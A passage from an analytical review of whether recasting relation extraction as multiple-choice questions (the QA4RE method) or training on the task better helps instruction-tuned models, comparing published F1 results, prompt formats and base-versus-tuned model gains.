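The average gain grows steadily with model size, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. But that growth comes entirely from SemEval. On the three versions of TACRED, the two largest models gained less than the three smallest.

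On SemEval, the three smallest models did worse with QA4RE than with the direct prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models have trouble with the long input, since the QA4RE prompt contains 19 full sentences instead of 19 short labels. If they are right, size matters because a larger model can compare many options at once, and its advantage may have little to do with how well it transfers its practice at answering questions. For a rare task with only a few possible answers, the table gives no reason to expect recasting to help larger models more.

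Size is also a poor guide to the gain across model families. The OpenAI models code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 have 175 billion parameters, yet they gained 4.1 and 2.7 points, less than the smallest FLAN-T5 model. Zhang and colleagues think the reason may be that these GPT-3.5 models were trained with a variety of methods, which may be no better than standard instruction tuning at preparing a model for rare tasks.

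### What the QA4RE study concludes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recasting relation extraction as multiple choice makes instruction-tuned models much better at it without further training. They attribute the models' earlier weakness to the rarity of relation extraction in their instruction tuning, and argue that matching it to a common task "unlocks" an ability the models already had. They write that the FLAN-T5 results "strongly support" this hypothesis, and the abstract describes the results as "strongly verifying" it. They also conclude from a control experiment with the templates that the gains come mainly from the question-answering form.

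They are more cautious about how far the method extends. They say stronger models may benefit more, and they list as a limitation that text-davinci-001, an earlier model without strong instruction tuning, did not improve. They leave open whether more solved examples would help, and propose trying the approach on other rare tasks and model families.

Other researchers soon adopted QA4RE as a baseline, as in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025). *Relation-Aware Prompting Makes Large Language Models Effective Zero-shot Relation Extractors* (Rahimi, Dumitru and Surdeanu, 2025) reports a prompting method that beats earlier zero-shot methods by a large margin. But QA4RE has not displaced the direct prompt. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) still uses a prompt for frontier models that lists the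 permitted labels and requires exactly one.

The practical conclusion is well supported for the models of 2022 and early 2023, provided that the options are well written and false relations do not do too much harm. The causal conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, because the study used only models that were already trained and so did not vary how many questions or relations a model was trained on.

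## The view that models should be trained on the rare task itself

A new prompt doesn't change the model, so recasting a task can only draw on what the model has already learned. Relation extraction also depends on conventions, such as whether "Ana Silva of Porto" counts as a statement that Silva lives there, and how clearly a sentence must express any relation for it to count. QA4RE's multiple-choice format raised average scores by up to 8.6 points, but it leaves the model to infer both conventions. Training on labelled sentences would show the model how annotators decide. On this view, developers should add any task type that is missing from the mixture.

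In *Do Instruction-tuned Large Language Models Help with Relation Extraction?* (2023), Li, Polat and Groth cited the QA4RE paper's explanation that relation extraction is too rare in training. In response, they trained Dolly-v2-3B, an open instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on 102,400 examples from REBEL, a dataset of Wikipedia text with 1,079 relations. The model had to find the entities as well as the relation. Its micro F1 was 28.5, compared with 68.9 for GenIE, a specialised system trained on all 3.1 million examples.

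The score of 28.5 is probably too low. Two evaluators checked the 453 facts that the model extracted from 100 texts. Both accepted 274 of them, but 184 of those 274 were missing from REBEL's labels. However, Li and colleagues give no score for Dolly before the extra training, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Definitions in the prompt

Other researchers trained models on many extraction datasets at once, so that the models might also handle types they had never seen. InstructUIE (2023) is an 11-billion-parameter model built on FLAN-T5, and its instructions name the types to extract. GoLLIE, from the same year, has 7 billion parameters and also takes annotation guidelines, the definitions that human annotators work from. Its prompt gives each type as a Python class. De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEX*, use the same format. In that style, an invented prompt for the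 Ana Silva sentence might look like this:

```
class CityOfResidence:
    """A city where a person lives. "X of Y" counts.
    A city that the person only visits does not."""
    person: str   # the resident
    city: str     # the city

text = "Ana Silva of Porto spoke to reporters."
```

The model then writes the answer as code:

```
[CityOfResidence(person="Ana Silva", city="Porto")]
```

Unlike the bare label `per:cities_of_residence`, the definition specifies how to treat "of Porto". Training has the model apply many such definitions, so it may learn to apply a new one.

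Experts need a lot of time to write guidelines, so De La Fuente and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write them. For each of about 10,000 educational web pages, the model summarised the text, arranged the main points as structured data, wrote classes to fit them and filled in the classes from the text. A script then ran the code and discarded entries that failed. The resulting dataset has 28,677 different labels.

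They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on this synthetic data, on human-labelled data that included TACRED, or on both. The tests were seven datasets for entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as politician or country:

| Training | Mean F1 on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| Synthetic data | 37.1 |
| Human-labelled data | 62.8 |
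| Synthetic, then human-labelled | 64.2 |

Human labels added 33 points and synthetic data alone added 7. Adding synthetic data to human labels gained only 1.4 points, about as much as scores vary between runs. Doing so helped most where one type is a special case of another. For example, F1 for "scientist", which models tend to confuse with "person", rose from 38.4 to 51.2. Scores for the catch-all type "other" fell, perhaps because it has no precise definition. The no-relation option, the most common decision on TACRED, is also a catch-all, so definitions may help least there.

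These results are weaker evidence about unseen labels than they look, because five of the seven test sets come from one collection, CrossNER, and over 90% of its type names also occur in the synthetic data. The overlap is at most 15% for the relations in ACE 2005, an older extraction dataset. A model that writes its own guidelines from web pages seems to cover common entity types well but relations poorly.

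Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, measure more directly what definitions add. In their tests, GoLLIE's mean F1 across 15 entity datasets was 44.3 with its definitions and 34.8 without them. Some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar format of a class with no definition.

### New lists of relations

Training on extraction helped the older models much less with new relations than with new entity types. The same study, from October 2026, introduced CALON, an extraction model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compared it with GoLLIE and InstructUIE on CrossRE. This test set covers six subject areas with 17 relation types, and none of the three models had trained on it. Each model had to find the entities itself:

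| Model | Parameters | F1, relation names only | F1, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructUIE | 11 billion | 3.8 | – |
| GoLLIE | 7 billion | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| CALON | 0.6 billion | 23.0 | 36.0 |

CALON's advantage may come from training on a much wider range of relations. About 41% of its training examples are for relation extraction, and its synthetic data alone contains some 54,000 relation-type names. But CALON also scores each pair of entities against every relation and a no-relation option, whereas GoLLIE and InstructUIE write out an answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

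Definitions don't always help CALON either. With the entities supplied, definitions raised its F1 on CrossRE from 29.1 to 45.4 but lowered it from 40.9 to 36.4 on eight other relation tasks.

Models must also be trained to reject pairs of entities that have no relation. When given only related pairs, GLiREL, an earlier model that also scores pairs, chose the right relation 40% of the time, and CALON did so 79% of the time. When Wang and colleagues gave the models every pair, GLiREL's average F1 was 2.6 and CALON's was 49.8. GLiREL named relations for far too many unrelated pairs, the same weakness that lowered FLAN-T5 XXL's precision with QA4RE.

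Training on extraction doesn't always beat a good prompt either. On Re-TACRED, CALON scored 38.4, and GoLLIE scored 20.5 even though it had trained on sentences from the original TACRED. FLAN-T5 XL, with almost no relation extraction in its training, scored 66.5 on a sample of Re-TACRED using QA4RE. The comparison isn't fair, because FLAN-T5 XL is five times CALON's size and used QA4RE's type filter, but it still makes it hard to argue that adding extraction data is always the better choice.

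### Training on extraction in question form

Developers can also combine the two remedies by rewriting the task as questions and training on them. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MAQInstruct*, did this for relations between events, such as one event causing another or happening before it. An invented example is "The storm closed the airport, which stranded 200 passengers." Under the usual instruction, the model receives two events, "closed" and "stranded", and must identify the relation between them. In *MAQInstruct*, it receives one event and one relation and must list every event that fits, such as all the events that "closed" caused.

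This reduces the number of questions. A text with 30 events has about 900 ordered pairs of events, but with four relations it needs only 120 of the new questions. On one test set, the number of queries fell from 631,486 to 17,780 and the running time fell from 813 minutes to 25.

Accuracy improved too. These are F1 scores on MAVEN-ERE, a dataset of event relations, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in the last two rows:

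| Model | Time order | Cause | Part of a larger event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no training on the task | 25.9 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| Small trained classifier | 52.1 | 30.9 | 23.7 |
| Llama 2, trained on pairs | 49.7 | 28.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2, trained on questions with several answers | 53.8 | 32.5 | 25.2 |

Both trained versions of Llama 2 scored far above GPT-4, a much stronger general model, and the question form added about four points. Not all of those four points come from the form, because *MAQInstruct* also has the model write out the grammatical links between events before it answers and uses a loss that ignores the order of the answers. On two other datasets, removing the grammatical links lowered scores by 3.3 and 3.9 points, and removing the special loss lowered them by 2.2 and 1.0. Xu and colleagues never tested the question form with both additions removed, so the form alone may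 have contributed little to accuracy.

### Small trained models against frontier models

The clearest results for this view come from June 2026. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* describes 30 training runs on five open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Ten of the runs used seven general relation extraction datasets, including TACRED and SemEval, with up to 200,000 examples per run. The tuned models then faced the official test sets of the same seven datasets, alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on them from the researchers. Every prompt listed the permitted labels:

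| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Mean F1 on seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, tuned | 2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, tuned | 2 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, tuned | 0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, tuned | 0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 66.2 |

In the headline comparison, the half-billion-parameter model scored 82.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 69.3, but the small model had two solved examples in its prompt and GPT-5.4 had none. Without them, the small model's lead shrinks from 13.5 points to 2.1. The 3-billion-parameter Llama beats both frontier models on all seven datasets even without the examples. On TACRED, for instance, it scored 63.0, against 53.1 for GPT-5.4 and 44.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

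The tuned models had trained on the same label lists used in the tests, so their scores don't measure how well they handle new relations. They had also learned how each dataset's annotators use the labels. Their lead over GPT-5.4 was especially large on PG-Fiction, a set of literary texts labelled by GPT-4o, where much of the task may be to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling patterns. The frontier models ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning, and the scoring accepted only exact labels. Newer models have since replaced both frontier models. The result is good evidence that training on a dataset greatly improves performance on that dataset, but weaker evidence that frontier models lack the skill.

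### How much frequency matters

If developers do add a rare task, how much of it do they need? Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted artificial tasks into the pretraining of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task used 100 ordinary words with a secret order. Each example had two of these words, followed by a third word that showed whether the first came before the second. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" might mean "yes". The models could not have learned the order from any other data. The frequency of examples varied across runs, from about a thousand in every batch of training data to one in every ten batches, which is about 5,000 over a full run.

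Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could then answer for pairs that had not appeared in training. The model also learned less from the same number of examples when Huang and colleagues gave it 100 every 100 batches instead of one in every batch. Smaller models partly forgot the task between sets of examples.

They explain this with a simplified model that has room for a fixed number of features. The usefulness of feature *j* of task *k* is

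$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where π is the task's share of the training examples and λ is how much the feature helps with that task. A model with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful ones. Suppose that each of two tasks has features worth 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and that one task supplies 95% of the examples. The common task's features are then worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05 and ranks fifth. A model with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. With room for five, it learns the rare task's main feature.

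CALON's results suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues counted how often each of the 150 entity types in their tests occurs in CALON's training data, then compared the counts with its F1 on each type. The rank correlation was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Average F1 was 58.8 for the rarest third of types, 54.8 for the middle third and 61.3 for the most frequent third.

Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of rarity. The secret word order has nothing in common with the rest of the training data, so a model can learn it only from examples that use it. A rare entity type such as "conference" shares almost everything with the common types. The model has already learned to find names and apply definitions from millions of other examples, and it learned the word "conference" in pretraining.

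"Rare" also means something different in each study. CALON's rarest third includes types with up to 13,400 mentions, and every type in the tests appeared somewhere in training, so the 0.04 figure can't show what happens when a type is absent. That figure also comes from comparing types that differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect of frequency. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the frequency.

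Relation extraction as a whole is somewhere between these two cases. It overlaps with inference and reading comprehension, and a prompt can describe it in familiar words, so it is much less isolated than a secret word order. Once a mixture includes relation extraction, adding another relation is more like adding another of CALON's entity types. This suggests that the first few thousand relation extraction examples matter most, and that their exact share of the mixture matters less.

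The June 2026 study fits this reading. If its general mixture sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, the mixture contained about 33,000 examples from TACRED, 3,900 from SemEval and 600 from CoNLL04, a small news dataset. The half-billion-parameter model still beat GPT-5.4 by 15 points on SemEval and by 12 on TACRED. It scored 99.3 on CoNLL04, although that dataset is easy and GPT-5.4 reached 92.6 with no training on it. CALON also gained about eight points on relations when its training data grew from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, and less after that.

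GenIE's results on REBEL point the other way. It scored 68.9 on micro F1 but only 30.5 on macro F1, which counts every relation equally. Li and colleagues think it does well on frequent relations and badly on rare ones. Their own model scored almost the same on both measures, at 28.5 and 27.3, so a model with broader earlier training may depend less on how frequent each relation is. CALON's correlation covers only entity types, so how much frequency matters for individual relations remains open.

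### What each remedy costs

A longer prompt takes little work to set up. QA4RE needs one template per relation and no training, and it works with closed models that users can't retrain. Writing templates for a new list of relations takes perhaps an afternoon. However, every sentence QA4RE processes then needs a long prompt and a fairly large model.

Training, by contrast, now takes only modest computing for small models, but the labels are expensive. In the June 2026 study, each run below a billion parameters took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. The finished half-billion-parameter model takes up less than a gigabyte and can run on an ordinary computer, which also keeps private documents in-house. TACRED has 68,124 training examples, and few organisations could label that many for their own list of relations. If the labels are bad, the model learns the mistakes, and it may even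 score higher for them when the test labels contain the same ones.

Training can also introduce new errors. In the June 2026 study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on all seven label lists scored only 27.7 without solved examples, because it answered with labels from the wrong datasets. Adding two solved examples in both training and testing raised the score to 82.4 but lengthened the prompt.

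Recasting is probably the better choice for a few hundred documents and a list of relations that keeps changing, while labelling training data is likely to be worth the expense for millions of documents and a fixed list. A small labelled set can be useful even without training, for example to set the no-relation threshold in Sainz and colleagues' inference method.

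## Whether the multiple-choice form helps without matching training

Under the alignment hypothesis, QA4RE's gains come from training on questions. But the lettered prompt may simply be clearer, in which case it would also help a model without that training. The control experiments in the QA4RE study rule out only part of this explanation, and one of the models that gained was probably a base model. On several other tasks, base models gain about as much from lettered options as instruction-tuned models do.

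### What else changes between the two prompts

Both prompts contain the same sentence, the same two entities and the same list of relations, with the no-relation option last. So QA4RE doesn't gain by showing the model choices that the direct prompt hides. The full wordings that Zhang and colleagues print differ in other ways:

| | Direct prompt | QA4RE |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Coded labels | English sentences |
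| Entities | On separate lines, as Entity 1 and Entity 2 | Written into every option |
| Order | Relations, then the sentence | Sentence, then the options |
| Request | Classify the relationship (once, at the start) | Find the option that follows from the sentence (at the start and again at the end) |
| Answer | A label of several tokens | One letter |

Any of these could help a model with no special training. With the label `org:parents`, for example, the model has to infer whether Entity 1 is the parent company or has one. The template "X has the parent company Y" makes this clear.

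Answering with a single letter may help because the models write a label one token at a time and take the most probable token at each step, which can lead them away from the most probable label when several others begin alike. Suppose that for Ana Silva and Porto, a model gives residence a probability of 40%, birth 32%, death 22% and no relation 6%. The labels for birth and death both continue with `city` after `per:`, while the label for residence continues with `cities`. If the tokens divide there, `city` has a probability of 54% and `cities` 40%, so the model writes `city` and ends up with `per:city_of_birth`. With letters there is only one step, and the model picks C, the letter for residence.

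Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, a sentence about a woman "of Seattle". Given a version of the direct prompt, the model does answer `per:city_of_birth`, but one example isn't enough to show why.

### Adding the templates to the direct prompt

Perhaps the models just didn't understand the labels. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added the templates to the direct prompt as explanations, so that one line became `per:cities_of_residence: Entity 1 lives in the city Entity 2`. They ran this version on TACRED with three OpenAI models:

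| Model | Direct | Direct with templates | QA4RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 39.2 | 39.7 (+0.5) | 47.8 (+8.6) |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.7 | 39.8 (−3.9) | 46.8 (+3.1) |
| text-davinci-003 | 48.1 | 49.8 (+1.7) | 59.4 (+11.3) |

The explanations made little difference to two models and hurt the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have made the task harder to understand, and conclude that QA4RE's gains come mainly from the question-answering form.

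That conclusion seems too strong. The added templates contain the words "Entity 1" and "Entity 2" instead of the names, so the model still has to look up which name each one refers to. It also has to write out a coded label, and the relations still come before the sentence. The control shows that explaining the labels isn't enough, but it doesn't test the other differences between the prompts.

It is also worth combining this control with the earlier test of badly worded options. For text-davinci-003 on TACRED, the two experiments together give F1 with and without each ingredient:

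| | No well-written templates | Well-written templates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 48.1 | 49.8 |
| Lettered question | 48.7 or 50.1 | 59.4 |

Good templates alone add 1.7 points, and the lettered form alone adds 0.6 or 2.0, depending on which crude set of options it uses. Together they add 11.3 points, for a score of 59.4. The score would be at most 51.8 if the separate gains added up, so at least 7.6 points of the gain appear only when the prompt has both.

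Practice with lettered questions can't easily explain this by itself, because the crude options were lettered too. But "The relation between X and Y is top members or employees" doesn't look like an answer in a real quiz, so those prompts may have matched the training format less closely. I don't see how to decide between these readings from F1 scores alone.

### Recasting the task as entailment

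Natural language inference is also common in instruction tuning. If a format helps because it is common there, recasting relation extraction as inference should also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues tried this by replacing the small inference model in Sainz and colleagues' method with text-davinci-003. The model answered "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" for each relation separately, and the threshold for "no relation" stayed at 0.5.

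| Prompt | TACRED | Re-TACRED | TACREV | SemEval | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.1 | 55.3 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| Entailment | 41.7 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| QA4RE | 59.4 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 55.8 |

The entailment version did worse than the direct prompt on every dataset, by 12.6 points on average. Zhang and colleagues give two explanations. First, the 0.5 threshold suits this model badly and rejects many real relations, and there is no good way to choose a better one without labelled data. Second, the model scores each relation separately, so any general bias towards some relations affects the final answer more.

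Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves how familiar the format is, so a common format clearly isn't sufficient. But the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, partly because outsiders don't know how much inference this model's training data contained. FLAN-T5 would have been a better model to test, since its mixture certainly includes inference.

Other work provides good evidence that seeing the options together affects a model's accuracy. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compares two ways of scoring models on ARC, a set of school science questions. In one, the model gets only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer's text the model finds most probable. In the other, the prompt lists all the answers. Showing the options raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 64% to 93% on the harder part of ARC, and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, another science test.

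Some questions make little sense without the options. For example, "puppy" is the correct answer to "Which of these has the greatest mass?" if the alternative is a chicken, but not if it is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions and found that 31% of the harder ARC set were of this kind. Even if scoring each option separately had reduced the model to guessing on all of them, that would explain only about 21 of the 29 points, so seeing the options probably helps with other questions too.

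They also help without instruction tuning. The original 65-billion-parameter Llama, a base model, went from 55.6% to 70.2% on the same test. Borchmann's results may explain why the entailment version did so badly, but they don't explain why QA4RE beat the direct prompt for relation extraction, because that prompt already lists every relation.

### How readily the models name a relation

A prompt can also change F1 by making a model more or less willing to answer "no relation". Recall divided by precision measures this, because the number of correct answers cancels out:

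$$\frac{R}{P} = \frac{\text{correct}/\text{real}}{\text{correct}/\text{predicted}} = \frac{\text{predicted}}{\text{real}}$$

These are the ratios on TACRED for all six models, worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Model | Direct | QA4RE |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.33 | 2.07 |
| code-davinci-002 | 2.58 | 1.73 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
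| FLAN-T5 XL | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 0.92 | 2.04 |

QA4RE had opposite effects on the two model families. The OpenAI models predicted far too many relations with the direct prompt, and QA4RE made all four more selective. The FLAN-T5 models predicted about the right number with the direct prompt and twice as many with QA4RE. Assuming about 200 of the 1,000 items state a relation, FLAN-T5 XXL's predictions rose from about 184 to 408, with about 70 more right answers and 150 more wrong ones.

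So part of FLAN-T5's gain on TACRED comes from choosing the no-relation option less often. One possible reason is the wording of that option, "X has no known relations to Y". This is literally false of a person and a city they once visited, even though "no relation" may well be the correct label. Adding the templates, including this one, to the direct prompt raised the ratio for all three OpenAI models in that control, most for text-davinci-002 (from 2.34 to 2.90). Another possible reason is that FLAN-T5 tends to avoid the last option in a list, which could be tested by shuffling the options.

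The results on the other datasets look better for QA4RE. On Re-TACRED, FLAN-T5 XXL's recall rose from 54.0 to 82.9 while its precision stayed at 56.6. On SemEval, both recall and precision rose by more than 11 points. Naming relations more often would normally lower precision, so on these two datasets the model must have become better at distinguishing relations from each other or from no relation.

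A fairer comparison would hold fixed the number of relations the model predicts. One could lower the probability of `no_relation` under the direct prompt until FLAN-T5 names as many relations as it does with QA4RE, then compare the F1 scores. This would be easy because FLAN-T5's weights are public.

### Clues in the options

Multiple-choice scores can also rise because the options reveal information about the answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they began to reason. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

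Slightly rearranged, their measure of exploitation for questions with *k* options is

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{open}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{open}}}{k}\right)$$

where *A* is accuracy with options or with an open answer. The bracket is the score a model would get by answering what it knows and guessing the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 77.3% correctly without options. Guessing among four options on the remainder would bring it to 83.0%, so only accuracy above that counts as exploitation.

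Raman and colleagues then hid the questions and showed only the options. Qwen3 32B still scored 13 points above guessing. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing scores 50%, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

Both relation extraction prompts list the same relations, so a model can eliminate unlikely ones equally well with either. But QA4RE states relations as complete claims, such as "Ana Silva lives in the city Porto", which a model may judge from memory or general plausibility without using the sentence it is supposed to read. This would be a particular problem for famous people, whose birthplaces appear often in the pretraining data. Running QA4RE with the sentence removed would measure how much of the score comes from judging claims this way.

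The same study has a worrying result for tasks with a no-relation option. Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer in some questions with a statement that no other option is correct. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model chose this statement in only 58% of the cases where it was right. If a model missed the no-relation option equally often on TACRED, it would name about 336 false relations in 1,000 items that contain only about 200 real ones. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and "no relation" is far more common in TACRED. Still, it suggests that a lettered format can lead even a reasoning model to choose a wrong option when none fits.

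### Prompts borrowed from other tasks

If familiarity is what helps, a model should do better with prompts from its training data than with new ones. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tested this on the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, using 95 prompts from 20 tasks. Each of the eight test datasets had a fixed set of answers, and Orlanski ran each one with prompts written for other tasks. A prompt for comparing a word's meaning in two sentences might therefore have a sum in place of one sentence and a list of numbers in place of the other.

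The prompts written for a dataset did best on only one of the eight datasets. Prompts from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, gave mixed results on the inference datasets. On RTE, the median accuracy was 73.3% with the MathQA prompts and 61.4% with RTE's own, which seems to favour recasting because T0 had trained on many multiple-choice questions and no inference. On CommitmentBank, however, the MathQA prompts scored 26.8% and the inference prompts 32.1%. On the three rounds of ANLI, the two sets of prompts were within about a point of each other.

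To compare prompts across datasets, Orlanski ranked them from 1 (best) to 95:

| Kind of prompt | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Answers listed | 33 |
| Answers not listed | 52 |
| Answers listed as separate options, such as "A) yes B) no" | 22 |
| Answers listed in another way | 36 |
| Not in T0's training | 42 |
| In T0's training | 50 |

Orlanski found that prompts from the training data ranked slightly lower than new ones, and that the number of tokens a prompt shared with the training prompts did not correlate significantly with its rank. This is evidence against the idea that familiar wording helps, but Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar wordings lowered accuracy. I give their finding more weight because they compared different wordings for the same task, whereas Orlanski's two groups of prompts came from different tasks and so differed in much more than familiarity.

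Clearly separated options ranked best, but T0's training included many lists of options, so the advantage may come from that training as well as from the clarity of the lists. To find out whether clarity helps on its own, we need to test a model that wasn't trained on such lists.

### Models with little or no instruction tuning

The QA4RE study includes two models that come close to lacking matching training. One is text-davinci-001, an earlier model without strong instruction tuning. Its average F1 fell 7.4 points, from 22.3 with the direct prompt to 14.9 with QA4RE. This fits the hypothesis, and general weakness can't fully explain the drop, because the smallest FLAN-T5 model started even lower, at 19.5 on the same samples, and gained 5.6 points.

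But the loss may have more to do with pretraining than with tuning. A Chinese copy of OpenAI's model index on cfanz.cn lists supervised tuning on human-written answers and top-rated model outputs as the training method for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Yet text-davinci-002 gained 2.7 points from QA4RE. It started from a different base model, pretrained on code as well as text, though the two may also have had different tuning data.

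That base model was code-davinci-002, which Zhang and colleagues count among their six instruction-tuned models. The index lists it as a base model, which in OpenAI's usage means it had no instruction tuning. A page about another OpenAI base model, *davinci-002*, states that such models "are not trained with instruction following". Code-davinci-002 still gained 4.1 points from QA4RE. If the index is right, a model with no instruction tuning benefited more than the model that OpenAI tuned from it.

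This comparison suggests the test that the study lacks. For any base model and its tuned version, one can calculate

$$D = \left(F_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{QA}} - F_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{direct}}\right) - \left(F_{\text{base}}^{\text{QA}} - F_{\text{base}}^{\text{direct}}\right)$$

where *F* is the F1 score with each prompt. The left bracket is the gain from recasting in the tuned model, and the right bracket is the gain in its base model. Whatever makes QA4RE a better prompt for both models equally cancels out. The alignment hypothesis predicts that *D* is positive. If *D* is near zero, the advantage comes from the prompt itself or from pretraining.

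For text-davinci-002, *D* is 2.7 − 4.1 = −1.4. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI developed further from the same line with reinforcement learning, *D* is 8.2 − 4.1 = +4.1 and is positive on all four datasets. The sign of *D* therefore depends on which tuned model is used. These models are also a poor test because OpenAI has not released their tuning data.

FLAN-T5 would be much better, since its mixture and its base model, T5, are both public. Zhang and colleagues needed only about four GPU hours for the largest FLAN-T5 model, so running T5 on the same prompts would take very little compute. A base model may produce unusable text with both prompts, but scoring only the permitted answers would avoid that.

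### Base and tuned models on other tasks

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, provide the numbers for a similar calculation on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested 11 base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the tuned version of each, in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt contains only the question or the start of a text, and the evaluator picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

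The table gives the lettered score minus the answer-text score, averaged over the 11 pairs from the published zero-shot results. *D* is the tuned figure minus the base figure:

| Benchmark | Base models | Tuned models | *D* | Pairs with positive *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | +36.9 | +35.8 | −1.1 | 4 |
| ARC, easier set | +27.8 | +25.2 | −2.6 | 3 |
| MMLU | +24.3 | +22.6 | −1.7 | 4 |
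| OpenBookQA | +28.4 | +30.7 | +2.3 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | +30.9 | +28.5 | −2.4 | 6 |
| HellaSwag | −41.9 | −30.8 | +11.0 | 9 |
| PIQA | −19.6 | −15.9 | +3.7 | 6 |
| WinoGrande | −9.7 | −5.3 | +4.4 | 11 |

On the first five benchmarks, which consist of ordinary questions, base models gained 24 to 37 points from the lettered format, and instruction tuning added nothing on average. This is the best evidence that lettered options can help without instruction tuning. It isn't a direct test of QA4RE, because the answer-text format leaves out the other options, while the direct prompt includes them. Recent base models may also have seen many quizzes in pretraining, so they may have had practice with the format even without instruction tuning.

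The lettered format did much worse on the last three benchmarks, which require the model to continue or complete a text. Lee and colleagues think this is because models learn to continue text during pretraining, which makes the answer-text format more natural for such tasks. Multiple choice seems to suit tasks in which the model must compare the options, probably including relation extraction, but it is not a better format in general.

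Tuning reduced the disadvantage on these three benchmarks, as the alignment hypothesis predicts. The clearest case is Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) on HellaSwag. With letters, the base model scored 25.2%, no better than guessing, and the tuned model scored 86.3%. With the answer-text format, both scored about 81%. So the base model could already choose between the endings but couldn't give its choice as a letter. A single solved example in the prompt raised the base model's lettered score to 74.6%, which suggests that much of what tuning added was the ability to use the format.

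The averages don't show that the results differ by model family. On CommonsenseQA, *D* is positive for all six Llama and Mistral pairs and negative for all five Qwen pairs. The tuned Qwen models normally reason before they answer, and this scoring method prevents that, which may be why they did worse than their base models.

Lee and colleagues also tried to choose the better format for each question using rules about its wording. For example, they assigned a question to the answer-text format if an option could complete it as a sentence. On eight of nine benchmarks, a classifier trained on these judgements did worse than using the better single format for every question, and on OpenBookQA the gap was 17 points. A format that looks natural to a person evidently does not always suit the model, so anyone recasting a rare task should test the new version before relying on it.

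Even if *D* were clearly positive for relation extraction, researchers could not tell from it which part of the tuning was responsible, because tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a list of answers and answer questions all at once. To separate these effects, they have to change the training mixture.

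## Whether practice on a format in training causes the gain

Training a model on multiple-choice questions raises its scores on new multiple-choice questions, and the improvement often doesn't carry over to other formats. This supports part of the alignment hypothesis, but the experiments used knowledge questions and text completion, not relation extraction. Their evidence of causation also varies in strength, because some researchers changed what a model trained on, some measured one model at successive points in training, and others compared finished models whose training differed in many ways.

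### Older and newer base models

The largest study both compared models and changed their training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, split 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. From about that time, some developers reported adding instruction data to pretraining or rewriting pretraining text to resemble question answering. Others chose pretraining data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. A newer base model may therefore have practiced test formats a lot without any instruction tuning.

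Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the gap at equal compute with the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

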